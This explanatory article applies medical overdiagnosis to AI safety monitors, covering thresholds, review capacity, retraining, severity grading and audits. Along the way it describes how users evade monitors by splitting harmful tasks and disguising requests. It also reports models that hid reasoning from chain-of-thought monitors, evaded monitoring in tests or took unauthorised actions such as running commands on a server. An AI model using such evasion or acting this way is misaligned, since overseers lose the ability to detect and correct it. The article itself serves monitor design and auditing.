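# Overdiagnosis in AI safety monitors: when more flags catch less that matters

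## What safety monitors do, and what overdiagnosis means

A safety monitor is a classifier or language model that reads conversations with an AI system, or the actions of an AI agent, and flags some of them. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. A flag signals that a case needs blocking, rerouting or review. Operators use monitors because people cannot read millions of conversations.

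In medicine, overdiagnosis means detecting a real condition that would never have harmed the patient. Doctors worry about it most in cancer screening, where more sensitive tests have sometimes led to many more diagnoses without reducing deaths. Similarly, a safety monitor may flag more and more real violations, nearly all trivial, while the few that could do serious damage go undetected or sit unread in a longer queue.

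### From text to flag

In most monitors, a classifier gives each text a score, and a threshold set by the operator turns that score into a yes or a no. The technical notes *OpenAI Moderation API* describe OpenAI's moderation service for developers, which returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with an overall yes-or-no flag. Microsoft's cloud service uses a severity scale instead. Under its *Default safety policies*, it blocks a request when the prompt or the model's answer exceeds a severity threshold in a category such as violence or self-harm.

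A classifier's confidence in a flag is easily confused with the severity of what it flagged. It can assign a probability near 100% that a schoolyard insult is an insult, but only about 50% that a chemistry question is part of an attempt to cause serious harm. An operator who raises the confidence threshold keeps the obvious cases, which aren't necessarily the most serious.

Monitors also have different targets. Some look for misuse by users. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a classifier that sorts GPT-5 requests by risk, with enforcement aimed at suspicious biological or chemical activity. Others watch the model itself for deception or misbehaviour. The system in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* reads an agent's reasoning and actions to check whether the agent interprets its instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. Others look for jailbreak attempts,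 which are prompts written to make a model break its own rules. Microsoft screens for these alongside its categories of harmful content.

Which cases count as serious depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. A jailbreak attempt breaks the rules even if the model refuses or the user only wanted a rude poem. An agent that accidentally deletes the wrong database causes damage without anyone intending harm.

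A flag can lead to anything from a pause to a ban. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, then release it or stop the request. Around the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed some users a notice offering a retry with a faster model that might be less capable with complex requests. An organisation that repeatedly hits high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to GPT-5 if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious hacking activity can lead to temporary limits on access during a review. The misalignment monitor can end a conversation, and developers have no general way to resume it. The monitor also runs asynchronously, so the agent may have finished the worrying action before the monitor reacts.

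According to OpenAI, a misalignment flag means that the agent's actions need review, and it "does not establish that the user violated a policy" or that the agent disobeyed. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI tells users that a safety-check notice does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation. The company also says that its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

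### The basic measures

Four fractions describe how well a monitor separates violations from everything else. Suppose a million conversations contain 1,000 violations. The monitor flags 900 of the violations and 9,990 of the 999,000 conversations that break no rule.

| Measure | Fraction | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | violations ÷ all conversations | 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Recall | violations flagged ÷ all violations | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
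| False-positive rate | harmless conversations flagged ÷ all harmless conversations | 9,990 ÷ 999,000 = 1% |
| Precision | violations flagged ÷ all flags | 900 ÷ 10,890 = 8.3% |

The monitor wrongly flags only one in a hundred harmless conversations, but harmless conversations outnumber violations so heavily that eleven of every twelve flags are false positives.

Recall and precision also count every violation equally, whether it is serious or minor. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 violations are serious. One monitor flags all 100 serious violations and 800 minor ones. Another flags 20 serious violations and 880 minor ones. Both have a recall of 90%, and if they have the same number of false positives, they also have the same precision. To tell them apart, the operator needs severity-specific recall, the share of violations at a given level of severity that the monitor flags. For serious violations,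 it is 100% for the first monitor and 20% for the second.

### Overdiagnosis in medicine

Welch and Black (2010), in *Overdiagnosis in Cancer*, describe two ways a real cancer can be harmless. It may never progress, and may even shrink, or it may grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. Even a fast-growing cancer can count as overdiagnosis if doctors find it very early in a patient with little time left to live.

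Overdiagnosis differs from a false positive, in which a test indicates cancer but further examination finds none. In overdiagnosis, the pathologist correctly reports a cancer. A second, more accurate test would therefore correct a false positive but confirm an overdiagnosed cancer.

Doctors cannot tell at the time which patients they have overdiagnosed, so they tend to treat them all. They can confirm that a patient was overdiagnosed only if the patient goes untreated and dies of another cause, so the better evidence comes from whole populations and long trials. Welch and Black review a mammography trial in Malmö, Sweden, in which doctors had found 741 breast cancers in the screened group after ten years and 591 in the control group. If screening had only found the same cancers sooner, the control group would have caught up. Fifteen years later, the difference had fallen only from 150 cancers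 to 115, which is about a quarter of the cancers that screening had detected.

Overdiagnosis on this scale requires a large amount of disease that causes no symptoms, which Welch and Black call a reservoir, and a way to detect it. The thyroid's reservoir is very large. Pathologists in Finland examined thyroids from 101 autopsies, in slices 2.5 mm apart, and found small cancers in 36%. They estimated that with thin enough slices the figure would approach 100%. Yet the lifetime risk of dying of thyroid cancer, or of having it spread through the body, is about 0.1%.

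South Korea began finding hidden thyroid cancers almost by accident. Its national cancer-screening programme of 1999 did not cover the thyroid, but clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound as an extra for $30 to $50, according to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014) reported in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* that the rate of diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times that of 1993, while mortality stayed stable. Nearly all the patients were treated, and about two thirds had the whole thyroid removed. Among more than 15,000 who had surgery, 11% developed a shortage of the hormone that regulates calcium and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

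The mix of cases changed as well. Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea*, examined the records of 5,796 patients and found that tumours under 20 mm made up 94.4% of the increase between 1999 and 2008. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body fell from 5.4% of cases to 1.3%. Their share fell because far more small cancers were found, while the incidence of these dangerous cancers hardly changed.

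Not everyone accepts that overdiagnosis explains the whole rise. Park and colleagues cite American research that found large tumours increasing along with small ones. What happened in Korea after the boom is also harder to interpret than the boom itself. Diagnoses fell steeply after 2012. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* that the death rate from the disease then rose among diagnosed patients, from 0.76 per 1,000 person-years for those diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. They ask whether doctors had begun to overlook high-risk patients.

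Some of that rise is expected, because the harmless cases dropped out of the denominator. The 2018 patients also had at most two years of follow-up, which gives early deaths more weight. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that mortality in the population as a whole did not fluctuate between 2006 and 2015, while incidence more than doubled and then fell by almost half. Overdiagnosis therefore seems to account for most of the boom in Korea, but it remains unclear whether the later drop in diagnoses seriously harmed some patients.

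Screening also favours mild disease, an effect known as length bias. If 100 slow tumours and 100 fast ones arise every year, and a scan can detect a slow tumour for four years before symptoms appear but a fast one for only six months, a single round of screening will find about 400 slow tumours and 50 fast ones. The scan detects both kinds equally well, but slow tumours remain detectable for longer.

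*Screening and overdiagnosis* (Bulliard and Chiolero, 2015) attributes overdiagnosis in medicine to more sensitive tests, which find smaller abnormalities, and to broader definitions of what needs treatment, which class more people as sick. *Clinical dichotomania* (Llewelyn, 2023) gives an example of the second cause. Doctors diagnosed a disorder in people with diabetes when the protein in their urine reached 20 micrograms a minute, but few patients between 20 and 40 developed kidney disease within two years. Raising the threshold to 40 would reclassify 36% of those treated as overdiagnosed. Raising it to 80 would reclassify 72%, but would leave some people untreated whose risk was as high as 15%.

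### The same ideas applied to monitors

For a monitor, the reservoir is the many minor violations in ordinary traffic. For example, a student might paste in a jailbreak from a forum to see whether it works, or an agent might open one file more than its task required. Both are real violations under a strict policy, so a reviewer would be right to confirm them. They are low-severity true positives, and flagging them is overdiagnosis when they would have caused no harm worth acting on.

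Operators find more of these cases when they lower the threshold, install a more sensitive classifier or give the monitor more to read. The overlap between the scores of serious and minor cases determines how the mix of catches changes as the threshold falls.

Widening the definition takes even less effort. The open-weight classifier described in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) applies whatever written policy its operator supplies, so adding a sentence to the policy can create a new class of violation. The usual measures can then improve even though the monitor hasn't. If a stricter policy turned 3,000 of the 9,990 false positives in the table into violations, the monitor's precision would rise from 8% to 36%, although it would flag exactly the same conversations.

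Length bias carries over less neatly from medical screening to AI monitoring. A monitor that reads every message still has more chances to catch a longer violation, even though it doesn't take a single snapshot as a scanner does. If it has an independent 20% chance of flagging each offending message, it will catch a violation spread over ten messages 89% of the time and a single-message violation 20% of the time. Persistent, clumsy rule-breakers will then be overrepresented among the flags. Whether they are also less dangerous is an empirical question. A serious cyberattack may take hundreds of steps, in which case the bias helps the operator catch it.

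Welch and Black also describe a feedback loop in which the more overdiagnosis a test causes, the more popular it becomes, because people whose harmless cancer was found by screening believe the screening saved their lives. An operator can likewise report a blocked jailbreak that would have led nowhere as a harm prevented.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike tumours, attackers can adapt to the system that screens for them. Welch and Black suggest that doctors might simply ignore small abnormalities, a rule that tumours cannot exploit. But an attacker who learns that an operator ignores minor flags can split a dangerous task into requests that each look minor. Every block also gives the attacker some information about which requests get blocked.

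A minor violation may be the first step of a serious one, so some minor flags could be worth having. Similarly, screening for cervical and colorectal cancer lets doctors remove a precursor before it becomes a cancer. Welch and Black find little evidence of overdiagnosis for these two cancers, and diagnoses of both are falling despite widespread screening. For small lung nodules, doctors wait for evidence of growth before a biopsy, and OpenAI's practice of escalating against organisations that repeatedly hit high thresholds resembles that approach. It works only if the operator can link one request to the next, and an attacker can make this difficult by using several accounts.

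AI monitoring has no equivalent of a death register, and this is the hardest difference from medicine to get around. Kim and colleagues could link insurance records covering more than 97% of South Koreans to official causes of death. An operator who lets a suspicious conversation through will rarely learn what the user did afterwards, and one who blocks it never sees what would have happened. The worst outcomes are also so rare that a year without one provides little evidence of how well the monitor works.

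Misbehaviour by the model leaves more evidence of harm than misuse does, since the injured party is often the user. OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI judges that search millions of conversations for cases where a model went wrong and explain the perceived impact on the user. Users had complained about some of the problems the judges found in the conversation itself. A user who gets help with a crime has no reason to complain, so for misuse the operator has to estimate the harm from the conversation alone.

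## How a higher flag rate changes the mix of cases caught

To see the effect of a lower threshold, suppose that out of a million conversations, 20 are serious violations, 2,000 are minor ones and the other 997,980 are harmless. A monitor gives each conversation a single score, and its operator can choose between a strict threshold and a loose one.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Extra flags |
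|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violations flagged | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| Minor violations flagged | 400 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 100 | about 4,990 | about 4,890 |
| All flags | 514 | 6,408 | 5,894 |
| Serious share of flags | 2.7% | 0.28% | 0.07% |

With the loose threshold, the monitor catches 70% of all violations instead of 20%, but 1,000 of the 1,004 extra catches are minor. Recall for serious violations rises only from 70% to 90%.

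At the strict threshold, reviewers read about 37 flags for every serious case they find, and at the loose one about 356. Loosening the threshold adds 5,894 flags and yields four more serious cases, or one for about every 1,470 extra flags. Both averages understate this figure because they include the first 514 flags, which the operator would have had anyway. Whether the extra flags are worthwhile depends on how much more a serious catch matters than a minor one, and on the burden of handling each flag.

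### Why a lower threshold cannot lose a serious flag

The serious share of the flags falls by a factor of ten, but the loose threshold still catches all 14 serious cases that the strict one catches. If the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.6, any conversation that scores at least 0.9 also scores at least 0.6, so the 6,408 loose flags include all 514 strict ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of target cases flagged against the share of other cases flagged as the threshold moves from strict to loose. Because loosening the threshold only adds flags, the curve never slopes downwards, as Gneiting and Vogel show in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018).

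In the kidney trial that Llewelyn reanalysed, 62 of the 196 patients in the control group had more than 80 micrograms a minute of protein in their urine, and 20 of these developed kidney disease within two years. Of the other 134 patients, who had between 20 and 80 micrograms, 10 did. A doctor who diagnoses at 20 instead of 80 therefore finds 30 future cases instead of 20, but the share of diagnosed patients who develop the disease falls from 32% to 15%.

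The argument holds only if the same classifier scores the same conversations against a single threshold. If an operator loosens the threshold for insults and tightens the one for weapons to keep the total number of flags steady, the monitor can miss serious cases it used to flag. A language model may also score the same conversation differently the second time, though the score would have to fall from 0.9 to below 0.6 for the conversation to go unflagged at the looser threshold.

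Comparing different weeks can make a looser threshold appear to catch fewer serious cases. Suppose each week brings a million conversations, and serious cases arrive independently at an average of 20 a week. The monitor catches an average of 14 a week at the strict threshold and 18 at the loose one, but both numbers typically vary by about four in either direction. An operator who switches from strict to loose would see fewer serious catches in the second week about one time in five, just by chance. Scoring the same conversations against both thresholds avoids this problem.

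A monitor that ends a conversation at the first flag can cause a real loss. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 conversations between users, AI agents and their tools. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. The researchers marked the stretch of each attack from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the goal. With false positives capped at 10% of harmless conversations, most of their monitors flagged 78% to 96% of these attacks, but placed the first flag inside the marked stretch in only 14% to 50%. Almost all of the shortfall came from flagging too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

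Lowering the threshold can only move the first flag in a conversation earlier. The operator still stops the attack, but a reviewer who sees only the conversation up to that flag may record a serious case as minor or as a false positive.

### When reviewers cannot read every flag

Flagging a serious case helps only if someone reads the flag. Suppose reviewers have time to read 1,000 flags. At the strict threshold, they read all 514 flags and find all 14 serious cases among them. At the loose threshold, if they read the flags in random order, they get through 16% of them and find about 3 of the 18 serious cases, with a 5% chance of finding none. They would need to read nearly 5,000 flags to find 14 serious cases on average.

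When flags exceed review capacity and reviewers take them in no useful order, a lower share of serious cases among the flags means that reviewers can expect to find fewer serious cases. The expected number is the review capacity multiplied by that share, or 1,000 × 0.28% = 2.8. This assumes that reviewers stay equally accurate through the longer queue.

Reviewing in score order removes the problem. The 514 strict flags are the highest-scoring of the 6,408 loose ones, so reviewers reach them first and find the same 14 serious cases. They then have 486 reviews left for lower-scoring flags, where serious cases are so rare that they have only about a 30% chance of finding another. With any threshold that lets through at least 1,000 flags, reviewers read the same 1,000, and lowering it further only lengthens the queue. Pramod and colleagues therefore base a monitor's setting on review capacity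 rather than a precision target.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, formalise this kind of review for language models that grade their own answers to mathematics problems. They measure recall at a review budget, which is the share of all wrong answers that reviewers find when they check a fixed number in score order, with ties broken at random. They also show why a common summary of a classifier's quality can mislead. The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen target case outscores a randomly chosen other case, with ties counting as half. If *p* is the share of target cases in the population, then

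average recall over all budgets = *p*/2 + (1 − *p*) × AUROC.

When target cases are rare, AUROC is almost exactly the average share of them caught across all review budgets, from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything. Every budget counts equally, so budgets of up to 1,000 reviews in a million add at most 0.001 to the average. If a monitor ranked the 20 serious cases in places 1,001 to 1,020 out of a million, its AUROC for serious cases would be about 0.999, but reviewers with time for 1,000 flags would find none of them. In one of Gulati and Wunder's comparisons, the AUROCs of two scores did not differ detectably, but one score found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when reviewers could check 5% of the answers.

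Reviewing conversations in score order also works only if the scores are fine-grained enough to rank them. Many language-model monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10, so thousands of conversations can share the top score. If 1% of harmless conversations tied at the top with the 14 serious cases and 400 minor ones, reviewers who checked 1,000 conversations would find only one or two of the 14. Raising the threshold would not help, because any threshold low enough to flag the serious cases would also flag everything tied with them.

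Such ties occur in practice. One monitor that Pramod and colleagues built gave the maximum score to about a quarter of harmless conversations. They tested another on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. In the harmless conversations in that test, the agent had ignored the hidden instruction. Even when each score was the average of five readings, every threshold that flagged any conversations flagged at least 63% of the harmless ones.

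Few review queues rank cases by score alone. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator of Facebook's human review system, in which the value of a review can depend on how severe the content is, how many people will probably see it and how long the review takes. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), one version of Meta's formula adds a constant to the predicted future views and multiplies the result by severity. Nobody knows the severity until a reviewer has looked at the content, so the queue has to use a prediction.

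Volunteer moderators are less systematic. Among the Reddit moderators in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), some started with reports from people and others with posts an automatic filter had held back. One worked from oldest to newest but took severe cases first, while others thought only clearing the whole queue mattered.

Oldest-first review ignores severity, as random order does, and it adds delay. If a million conversations arrive every day and reviewers clear 1,000 of the 6,408 daily flags, then after 30 days they are reading flags from the fifth day. Waits can rise sharply even when reviewers can still keep up with the queue. In one simulation, Makhijani and colleagues reassigned a queue so that reviewers were busy 99.6% of the time instead of 96.4%, and the average time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. They also simulated a compromise that ranks each flag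 by the predicted chance that it will need escalation, plus a term that grows with its age. As they gave age more weight, reviewers missed fewer deadlines but took longer to reach the urgent cases.

### Replacing or retraining the classifier

A new classifier rescores every conversation, so it may not flag all the ones that the old classifier flagged. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that negative flips were common when researchers updated language classifiers.

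Suppose the operator retrains the monitor on the 1,418 violations that it flagged at the loose threshold and reviewers confirmed. Only 18 of them are serious, so a classifier could learn to recognise all the minor ones, miss every serious one and still classify 98.7% of these violations correctly. Say the retrained monitor flags 1,700 minor violations and 10 serious ones. Overall recall rises from 70% to 85%, but serious catches fall from 18 to 10. Losing eight cases would barely change a negative flip rate computed over a million conversations, but those eight are 40% of all the serious cases. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* suggests that developers can measure flips on a fixed collection of critical cases, which would make this loss obvious.

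In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed a similar trade-off when they retrained a small language model as a monitor. After training on safety and permission violations in code, its miss rate for those cases fell from 59% to zero, and it wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless ones. But its miss rate rose from 49% to 86% for specification gaming in code, where a model exploits a loophole in its task instead of solving the intended problem. Training on every category at once still left the miss rate for specification gaming at 70%. Training on examples of sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken view, reduced misses almost everywhere, but the monitor then flagged 64% to 93% of harmless cases.

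After retraining, Yang and colleagues' monitor improved on violations that were easy to collect in bulk and got worse on a subtler kind. This suggests that if an operator's serious cases are also rare and subtle, retraining could easily make the monitor miss more of them. The experiment doesn't establish that retraining loses serious cases in particular, because Yang and colleagues did not grade the cases by severity.

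### Widening the policy

A broader policy can reduce the number of serious cases reviewers find, even if the classifier applies the old rules as before. Suppose the operator keeps the strict threshold and adds a rule against rude language, which produces 2,000 more flags, all correct but minor. Precision rises from 81% to 96%. If reviewers read 1,000 flags in random order, they now find about 6 serious cases instead of 14.

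Adding the new rule to the same prompt may also change the old flags, since the language model then reads every conversation with different instructions. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips are most likely when a classifier gains new categories. Its experiments used images, and the result applies most directly to monitors that sort their flags by type. Such a monitor could move a serious case into a new, milder category with a slower queue. Running the new rule as a separate check with its own score leaves the old flags unchanged, although reviewers must still divide their time between the old flags and the new ones.

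### Users who change their behaviour

If every flag leads to a block, the loose threshold gives offenders more blocks to learn from. Suppose five of the 18 people behind the serious cases learn to phrase their requests so that they score below 0.6. The monitor would then catch 13 serious cases, one fewer than the strict threshold caught before anyone adapted. Users learn much less from a flag that only sends their conversation to a reviewer, at least until the operator acts on it.

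Users can notice some responses that stop short of blocking them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse a broader range of potentially dangerous requests from users flagged as high risk. An offender who notices the extra refusals could infer that they had been flagged. Legitimate researchers might also notice and reword their questions or go elsewhere. In either case, the operator can no longer predict the effect of a lower threshold by replaying old conversations.

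### When the mix shifts toward minor cases

In the invented example, lowering the threshold raises serious catches from 14 to 18, a factor of 1.3, and minor catches from 400 to 1,400, a factor of 3.5. The serious share of true catches falls whenever serious catches grow by a smaller factor than minor ones, and here it falls from 3.4% to 1.3%.

Serious cases must tend to score higher, in a fairly strong sense, for their share of the cases caught to keep falling however far the threshold drops. The likelihood ratio for a band of scores is the share of all serious cases that lie in the band divided by the share of all minor cases that do. In the example, it is 3.5 above the strict threshold (70% of serious cases against 20% of minor ones), 0.4 between the thresholds (20% against 50%) and 0.33 below the loose one (10% against 30%). If the ratio never decreases as scores rise, each band that a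 falling threshold adds is no richer in serious cases than the bands above it.

Gneiting and Vogel prove that this condition is equivalent to two others. For severity, the first is that violations with higher scores are at least as likely to be serious as those with lower scores. The second is that the ROC curve for separating serious violations from minor ones is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the threshold falls. An operator with enough graded cases can therefore check the condition by plotting the curve, but a curve drawn from only 20 serious cases will be jagged whether or not the condition holds.

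Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, starts from the same condition, allows for tied scores, and derives a limit on how far the mix can shift. At any threshold, the monitor flags at least as large a share of the serious cases as of the minor ones. The percentage of caught violations that are serious therefore cannot fall below the percentage of all violations that are serious, which is 1.0% in the example. At the loose threshold, 1.3% of caught violations are serious, which is already close to that limit. Loosening the threshold further would hardly change the mix but would still flag many more harmless cases.

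A higher average score for serious cases doesn't guarantee any of this. Suppose most serious requests are blatant and score near the top, a few are carefully disguised and score near the bottom, and minor ones bunch in the middle. Lowering the threshold past the blatant cases first adds minor cases, then the disguised serious ones. Gneiting and Vogel point out that in the standard model, where both groups' scores follow bell curves, the ROC curve is concave only if both bell curves have the same spread. Serious cases that range from crude to expert would probably have more widely spread scores than minor ones.

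### When serious cases are disguised

Skilled offenders have good reason to make serious requests look ordinary. If enough of them succeed, loosening the threshold raises the serious share of true catches instead of lowering it. Suppose the strict threshold catches 2 of the 20 serious cases and the loose one catches 12, with the same minor and harmless flags as before. Serious catches grow sixfold while minor ones grow 3.5-fold, so the serious share rises from 0.5% to 0.85%. Each extra serious catch requires 590 extra flags instead of 1,470.

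The share of flags that are serious still falls, from 0.40% to 0.19%, because the number of harmless flags increases fiftyfold. An operator who watched only that share would see the usual signs of overdiagnosis, even though the loose threshold catches most of the offenders that the strict one misses.

Reviewing in score order helps much less here because the disguised cases are far down the queue. With 1,000 reviews, reviewers would find about 3 of the 12 in score order and about 2 in random order. So the looser threshold helps little unless review capacity grows with it.

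The split attacks that Pramod and colleagues tested are a disguise of this kind, and giving the monitor more context made them easier to detect. A monitor that judged each of the agent's messages by itself caught 78% of the attacks, with false positives held to 10%. One that judged each message using the whole conversation so far caught 94%. Adding context is a better remedy than lowering the threshold because it raises the disguised cases' scores, which moves them up the queue. However, the test included no minor violations, so it doesn't show whether split attacks score below them, which would require measuring recall separately by severity.

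Flag counts are also hard to interpret when monitors watch a model for deception, because the count can fall if the model misbehaves less or if it hides its misbehaviour better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other evaluations also found Astra better behaved, so much of the fall may well be real. But Astra was also less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and it sometimes went undetected in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring.

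A lower threshold catches hidden cases efficiently only if they still score somewhat higher than harmless conversations. If serious cases were disguised so well that they scored exactly like harmless ones, the loose threshold would flag 0.5% of them. With 20 serious cases in every million conversations, it would catch one serious case per ten million conversations.

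## Grading severity and auditing a monitor's catches and misses

In real traffic, the operator doesn't know how many conversations are serious, or which ones. The operator has to define "serious", have people grade a sample of flags against that definition, and estimate how many serious cases the monitor missed. Estimating the misses is the hardest part, because serious cases are rare and nothing marks the ones the monitor missed.

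### Writing a severity scale

Published severity scales differ in what they rate. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 3,801 harmful requests that combine text with an image, each with a severity score from 0 to 10. A score of 1 to 3 means minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 means irreversible harm short of death, and 7 to 10 means death or catastrophe. The score depends on the user's ultimate goal, and separate ratings record how well the text and the image hide that goal. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only the versions with bluntly worded text, and the disguised versions received the same scores.

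Auditors also need severity grades that don't depend on how well a request is disguised. If a scale gave disguised requests lower grades, a monitor that missed them would look better than it is. The tiers in *MME-Safety* have no obvious place for large but reversible harms, such as a week-long failure of a payment system with millions of users. They also don't reflect the number of victims, so a fraud that emptied a thousand pension accounts could rank below a threat to one person's life.

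*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used a scale that runs in the opposite direction, from 1 for highly dangerous to 7 for exceptionally safe. OpenAI's o3 model rated advice on health and money from three leading models, weighing the likelihood and severity of harm to a user who follows the advice, and the safeguards in the answer. Combining likelihood and severity in one number is a drawback for monitoring because a near-certain small loss can get the same score as an unlikely death.

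The judge in this experiment rated the same answers with and without a profile of the person asking. For highly vulnerable people, the profile lowered the typical score from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). For people of medium vulnerability, it lowered scores for health advice by about a point and hardly changed those for financial advice. Kempermann and colleagues then added personal details to the questions themselves, using either the details users said they would likely mention or the ones professionals thought most relevant. Neither set fully closed the gap between scores with and without the profile. The researchers did not formally validate the judge against human ratings, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

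Someone who grades a flag from a single message lacks context, like the judge without a profile. In misuse cases, context can raise or lower the grade. A question about sedative doses looks routine if the user is writing a nursing manual, but alarming if the user asked earlier how to drug a partner.

For each case, a grader should record how large the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how many people it would affect, how much the model's help added, and whether the model complied. If the operator stores these answers separately from the overall grade, it can later change its definition of "serious" without having people reread every case. Four invented cases show how the answers combine.

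| Case | Possible harm | Reversible? | Victims | Added by the model | Did the model comply? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets a rude poem with a jailbreak from a forum | Almost none | Yes | None | Almost nothing | Yes | Minor |
| A user gets working ransomware for an attack on a hospital | Deaths | No | Hundreds | Most of the code | Yes | Serious |
| A user asks for the same ransomware and gets nothing | Deaths | No | Hundreds | Nothing | No | Serious attempt, harmless answer |
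| An agent deletes a company's only customer records | Large financial loss | No | One company and its customers | All of it | Nobody asked for it | Serious |

The model's contribution is the hardest of these to judge, because the grader has to imagine what would have happened without it. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines "uplift" as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. By that standard, a model that writes 5,000 tailored scam emails in an hour adds a lot, even though the scammer could have written any one of them.

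When the model itself misbehaves, the actual damage can be a poor guide to severity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and judged the behaviour significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. These look like low-severity true positives, but a grader should also record what the same actions could plausibly have done elsewhere, since an agent that runs commands on a stranger's server may do little damage only because the server was unimportant.

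### Refusals, dual-use questions and split tasks

Suppose a monitor flags 20 requests for dangerous help, and the model complies with all of them. After an update, the model refuses 15 of them. If graders count only the harm the answers could do, the monitor's serious catches fall from 20 to 5, although it flagged the same 20 people. If they count only what the users wanted, a missed request that the model answered with working ransomware is graded no worse than one it refused.

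Grading the attempt and the answer separately avoids both distortions. Shi and colleagues do something similar when they rate the severity of each request and then measure how often models' answers contain harmful content. The grade for the attempt helps the operator decide whether to investigate the account, since a user who gets a refusal can reword the request or try another company's model. The grade for the answer shows how much harm the operator let through.

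A dual-use question, such as how a toxin damages nerves, could come from a medical student or a poisoner, and the grader usually can't tell which. It helps to record how severe the case would be if the user meant harm separately from how likely that is, because a single grade of "medium" could mean either a 1% chance of mass casualties or an ordinary fraud that is almost certainly under way. The grader can settle some of these cases by considering uplift, which is how much the answer would help someone do harm. An answer that repeats a standard textbook adds little, whoever asked for it.

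Short conversations are harder to judge. In assessing the risk of biological weapons, Anthropic considers sustained use of a model more dangerous than a single exchange. The blogger thezvi agrees that this is likely, but argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that one exchange could still substantially help someone stuck on a particular step. If so, a grader shouldn't lower a grade just because the conversation was short.

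Some harm is visible only across many conversations. Over a month, a user might ask for a script that sends bulk email, a copy of a bank's login page, a list of a company's accountants, and a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice. Each request is minor or harmless, but together they make a phishing campaign. The grader should treat them as one serious case, which the monitor has caught if its flags would lead a reviewer to the campaign. A grader who scored each conversation separately would rate all four as trivial, and would count one persistent offender with 200 flagged conversations as 200 catches.

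Anthropic organises its misuse investigations by actor and gives the actors internal names. It also argues that the danger from AI in hacking is greater across a whole attack than in developing exploits alone. Grading by actor works only if the operator can link an actor's conversations.

### Grading a sample of flags

A simple random sample of flags consists mostly of low-scoring ones. At the loose threshold in the earlier example, the monitor flags 6,408 conversations, of which only 514 also pass the strict threshold. A random sample of 600 flags would include about 48 of those 514. The auditor can instead draw 300 flags from those that pass the strict threshold and 300 from the rest. Each graded flag represents 1.7 flags in the first group and about 20 in the second, and the auditor weights the grades by these numbers to estimate the totals.

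Even so, 300 flags are too few to show whether the low band contains serious cases. The band has 4 serious cases among its 5,894 flags, so the sample has an 81% chance of including none of them. If it includes one, the weighting turns that case into an estimate of 20. Graders would have to read about 3,100 flags for a 95% chance of finding at least one. They could read fewer by having a stronger language model rank the whole band by possible severity. They would then read everything near the top of the ranking and sample the rest at random in case the ranking is wrong.

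Graders should not see the monitor's score. Someone who knows that a conversation scored 0.97 will expect to find something serious in it, so their grade will partly reflect the monitor's judgment. It also helps to remove the monitor's explanation and mix in some unflagged conversations, so that graders can't assume every conversation is suspicious. Graders should see the whole conversation, including anything that happened after the flag. Giving some cases to two graders shows how consistently people apply the scale. If a language model does the grading, it should differ from the one behind the monitor, or it may repeat the monitor's mistakes.

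Whenever a threshold, policy or model changes, the auditor should run the old and new versions on the same conversations and grade the cases where they disagree. After retraining, an auditor who grades only the new version's extra flags will see what it newly catches but miss everything it no longer catches. In the earlier retraining example, the eight lost serious cases would all be among the flags that only the old version raised.

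The severity scale should stay the same when the policy changes. An audit of the earlier rule against rude language will then show 2,000 extra flags and no extra serious catches.

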